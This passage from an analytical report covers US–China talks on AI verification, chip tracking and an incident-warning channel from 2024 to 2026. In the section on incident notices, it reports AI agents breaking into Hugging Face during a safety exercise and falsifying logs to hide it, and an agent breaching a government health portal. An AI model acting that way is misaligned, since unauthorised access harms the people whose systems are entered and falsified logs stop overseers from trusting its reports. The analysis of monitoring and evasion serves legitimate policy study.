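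Daley calls this requirement filterability. The statement that a country has complied must be separable from everything else the monitor might learn, and the inspected country must be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they were not meant to see is not enough. Daley wants designers to test how much leaks when a monitor asks many questions and combines the answers with other information.

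Of the four proposals, the log comes closest to allowing a check without exposing secrets, because the inspected side can see for itself that only hashes leave the building. But Daley still considers it conjecture that filtering can keep secrets from a hostile state. The best evidence he cites is recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Filters also can't limit what an intelligence agency works out from satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records.

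Daley also stresses that engineers cannot decide how much doubt is acceptable. During the test-ban talks, scientists discovered that a large underground cavity would muffle the tremor from a nuclear explosion. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and concluded that nobody could verify a ban. An opponent of an AI agreement, in Congress or in the Chinese army, could do the same with any of the evasions described here. Daley proposes that independent teams test such objections against threats agreed in advance, and publish their conclusions but not their methods. Scientists spent two decades on similar joint work for the nuclear test ban, and he thinks AI cannot wait that long.

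### China's objection to tracking in American chips

Location checks are among the proposals closest to use, and Beijing has already reacted to them. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification within six months of the bill becoming law, and to tell the Commerce Department if chips turned up where they should not be. House members from both parties introduced a companion bill the same month. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification.

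On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market. Washington had agreed about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell it again. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and said that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It offered no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer wrote that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers.

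Beijing also had a motive to discourage purchases of the H20, because doing so helped Huawei. Chinese buyers did not act as though Nvidia's chips were compromised. C4ADS traced purchases by universities and research institutes that continued until January 2026. The regulator's concern makes more sense as an objection to a feature that would report to Washington. It was also plausible to link tracking with remote shutdown, because Ansari describes proposals for chips that stop working if their location cannot be verified.

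### Whose tools would each side accept?

Beijing would very probably reject any check that depended on hardware designed by an American firm. The H100's secure area relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory, so anyone who accepts the chip's signature is trusting Nvidia and, indirectly, any government that can give Nvidia orders. Taking the chip apart would not rule out tampering. A 2026 survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent, who might alter individual transistors or swap a component inside the package. American software would be easier to accept, because Chinese engineers could read the code and build their own copy, but both sides would still have to trust the chip it ran on.

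Chinese-built tools would only reverse the problem. Ansari considers the most serious threat from a state to be a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, which spreads through an entire production run. Huawei could build a false counter into every chip it made. The American telecommunications regulator stopped approving new Huawei equipment in 2022 on security grounds, so American officials would hardly rely on the company's equipment to verify a treaty.

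Joint tools have better prospects. One American warhead system used ordinary commercial parts, bought without telling the supplier their purpose and selected at random, so nobody could know which ones to tamper with. The same approach would suit a data-centre log, with each side supplying its own processors and checking the other's. Lyu and colleagues' proposal for joint training and sealing suggests that some Chinese weapons scientists would find this natural. China also already hosts monitoring stations for the test-ban treaty, though these do not provide a view inside Chinese facilities.

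If Beijing accepted joint tools, it would probably start with commercial data centres and the size of training runs, where a filter protects most of the sensitive information. It would have much less reason to use them for chip holdings, since a trustworthy instrument would make an incriminating total harder to deny. Washington would have to install the same equipment in American data centres. OpenAI and xAI, which publish less about their training runs than DeepSeek does, might resist it as strongly as any Chinese company.

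## What China has said and done in AI talks since 2024

American officials have asked for China's warhead numbers for decades but do not appear to have asked for comparable figures on its AI yet. No official account of US–China talks on AI mentions either side requesting, offering or refusing to provide information about chip holdings, training runs or test results. The diplomatic record therefore can't show whether Beijing would refuse such a request. So far the two governments have discussed explaining how they test models and warning each other when something has gone wrong, but not reporting what their tests found.

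| Meeting or speech | Outcome | What either side would have to tell the other |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start a government dialogue on AI | Nothing |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | First round of the dialogue; a channel for AI incidents | Warnings, of a kind not yet defined |
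| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | An American expectation of exchanging testing practices | Methods |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A promise of more cooperation on AI risks | Nothing new |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side and brought officials from the agencies in charge of science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Some of these officials could presumably have answered questions about compute.

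Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. Afterward, each government published a short account. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI and the need to make the technology safe. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI rules. The Chinese account confirms part of what McGuire and The Economist's unnamed sources said about Geneva, that Beijing used the talks to complain about the controls. It doesn't mention anything China would have given in return for looser controls.

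In August 2024 the two governments said they would hold a second round at a suitable time, but had not done so when Biden left office. In September, China attended a summit in Seoul on military uses of AI but did not join the 60 or so governments that endorsed the summit's non-binding document. In November, Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

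The Lima statement is still the only specific commitment on AI that both sides have put in writing. It is also easy to satisfy. It does not define human control, so a general who approved whatever a computer recommended might comply with it. In May 2026, according to Concordia AI, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the two countries could build on it by bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and by agreeing on detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thought a total ban on AI in the systems that command nuclear forces was unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses were off limits. They could hardly do that without each saying something about how its own systems work.

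### The freeze

Concordia AI describes a two-year freeze after Geneva, during which the United States and China did not formally discuss AI risks. In 2025 the two governments were mostly occupied with a tariff war. Beijing never announced it was suspending the AI talks, and Chinese officials kept describing AI as a promising area for cooperation, as Xi did when he met Trump in South Korea that October. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for the government talks to resume. A month later, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

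The new American administration was at least as likely as Beijing to have caused the freeze. Trump had come to office promising to remove restrictions on AI and had little interest in discussing new ones with China. So the freeze is weak evidence for any of the three views.

### Beijing, May 2026

The talks resumed because of a summit during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Chinese foreign ministry announced afterward that the two presidents had had a constructive exchange on AI and would establish a government dialogue, but it gave no details of the agenda. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that the two countries should check the brakes before setting off.

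Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. When reporters asked about AI on 24 July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said only that China was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus, according to Eastmoney's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). Neither government explained the delay.

Meanwhile, some Americans were giving Chinese strategists a reason to be careful. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials supported the talks because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This was a sensible argument to make to Americans sceptical of talking to China. But Shen Dingli had accused Washington in 2009 of wanting almost exactly this kind of insight into China's armed forces, and a Chinese official who opposed disclosure could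 have cited the article as evidence.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first round took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report on the trade talks, mentioned it in one sentence at the end. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported that four days later the Commerce Ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, confirmed that the two men had held their first dialogue on AI within the existing mechanism for trade consultations. The talks also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce.

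*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Trump was less enthusiastic in public. On the morning he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi said that AI must always be under human control. Roytburg also reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Xi did not get them, but he agreed to continue the dialogue.

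The White House published the results late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, they included a Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

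Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting on 24 September, carried in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), did not mention the channel. Xi said the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, could keep discussing AI's risks and benefits, and should prevent its misuse. The remark about guarding against each other was probably aimed at the export controls. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence.

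### What an incident notice would contain

The analysts VOA interviewed broadly agreed on what should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. This had already happened on the American side, where nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought both leaders should be told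 quickly if an incident affected the command of nuclear forces or similarly critical systems.

Neither government can warn the other about something its own companies have not reported. Triolo therefore thinks that both would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other country, and give the work to technical staff, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution. Both countries have some of the necessary rules. Since November 2025 China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But China's rule might not cover an agent that misbehaves in a Chinese laboratory without damaging any network, and reports to California are not automatically passed on to Beijing.

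Triolo also told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. How much protection it needs depends on how much a notice has to contain. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's network, a useful first notice would give the time, the systems affected, whether the agents were still running, how to recognise their traffic, and a telephone number. It would not have to mention chips, training or even the model's name.

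American investigators would soon also ask which model it was, how it had got past its safeguards and what else it could do. If the laboratory had not released the model, the answers would in effect give Washington test results for a model it could not download. If the agents had been running on smuggled Nvidia chips, a detailed technical report might reveal that too. A Chinese company could therefore have reasons to report late or vaguely, whatever its government had agreed.

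Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the planned date, launch area and impact area of long-range missile tests at least a day ahead, but did not have to say how many missiles remained. American and Chinese officials could use a similarly short, fixed form for the first warning and discuss causes separately and voluntarily. That would make the channel easier to accept but much less informative.

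Having a channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An accident caused by a company's software might be easier to discuss than a balloon one government had sent over the other's territory. But if the accident looked like an attack, both governments might distrust the channel when they most needed it.

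### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, The Straits Times reported. He did not mention test results, chips or the size of training runs.

At the same event, Ambassador Xie called joint work by the two countries indispensable to better AI governance, according to World Journal's *川普下周訪中促AI對話 貝森特讚美中破冰 預告年底第4度川習會*. Xie neither confirmed nor rejected the exchange of testing practices in the remarks World Journal reported. Days earlier, He Lifeng and Bessent had spoken by telephone, and Xinhua reported that China had expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions. The American side had said China must deliver on its promises about farm purchases and critical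 minerals.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new rule on rented chips. Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

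American officials claimed more. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. In one version he gave, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation would start without a human. Only the first would cover a drone that picks its own target, which is a military decision but not the start of a major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that neither version appeared in any written statement after the talks.

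McGuire had treated nuclear launch decisions as a special case. If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it went further than McGuire had thought possible. But the only source for this agreement is one American official, whereas both governments reported the Lima statement. China also has a strong military reason to avoid limiting its use of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

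Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI at the White House on 20 November but gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimal limits. Asked what minimal meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, 張 (2026) reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

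Neither delegation had many people who could have worked out the details. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* listed the officials present. The Chinese officials included the vice-premier, the foreign and finance ministers, and the head of the economic planning agency. The Americans brought the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, the trade representative and White House staff. The list has no one from China's science ministry or internet regulator, which had both sent officials to Geneva, or from either country's AI testing bodies.

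The detailed work was left to the dialogue. The two governments set its next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Their teams had been settling the agenda, participants and topics in person and online, again within the trade mechanism. Analysts quoted by VOA had modest hopes for the dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Others suggested exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices, which would be the first time either government had told the other anything specific about its AI under the new dialogue.

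### The nuclear talks and the AI talks compared

On both AI and nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders have been most willing to state principles. Xi's statement that AI should remain under human control resembles China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Both are statements of intent that other governments can't check. American accounts of the AI meetings usually contain more specific commitments than Chinese ones. Washington may be exaggerating, which is plausible given Trump's and Bessent's loose descriptions, or Beijing may prefer not to make commitments in public, which is plausible given its nuclear record.

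The incident channel is China's clearest departure from its approach to nuclear arms. Beijing has refused to be bound to notify the United States of missile launches, but it has agreed in principle to a standing arrangement for AI warnings. This is only weak evidence that AI disclosure will go differently from warhead transparency, because the arrangement has no published threshold for when a warning is due and Beijing might still treat each notice as voluntary.

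China has suspended nuclear talks with the United States, citing Taiwan, but has continued to engage on AI. The two governments held one round of nuclear consultations, in Washington in November 2023, and American officials complained that China showed little interest in specific measures to reduce risk. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it would not discuss a new round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, with the nuclear talks still suspended, Xi agreed to the Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons. In December 2025 Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion, but Beijing still agreed to an AI dialogue the following May.

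Beijing may not have separated AI from Taiwan for good. In July 2024 there was no active series of AI meetings to suspend, and the two presidents' statement at their last summit was not a negotiation. Xi raised Taiwan alongside AI at the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, and warned in Shenzhen that the United States should avoid major setbacks in the relationship. Beijing could suspend the dialogue over a future arms sale. It has suspended military talks over Taiwan before, including after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island in 2022.

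The chip controls were a harder test of China's commitment to the AI talks because they concern the same technology. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the November rule but did not cancel the summit or the dialogue. The laboratory exchanges ended after the Cox Report, but China has much more to lose now. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. Beijing might have stayed in the AI talks mainly to protect its trade relationship. If so, its patience is weak evidence of how it views disclosure.

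The people in charge are different too. The foreign ministry's arms control department handled the nuclear consultations, and its diplomats have spent their careers defending secrecy about warhead numbers. He Lifeng and Bessent, who run the AI dialogue, also negotiate tariffs, minerals and farm purchases. This arrangement fits the view that China's willingness to disclose will depend on the terms, because the same two officials could exchange chip licences for information. But it also means that any trade dispute could disrupt the dialogue, and neither man's office tests AI models.

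So far Beijing has not asked for anything in return for talks alone. Washington has not yet tested whether it would want something in return for disclosing figures on its AI compute. In November, Bessent said that China was placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced chip it can buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own supply. If he is right, Washington has less to offer in exchange for a chip list than Mallaby's proposal assumes.
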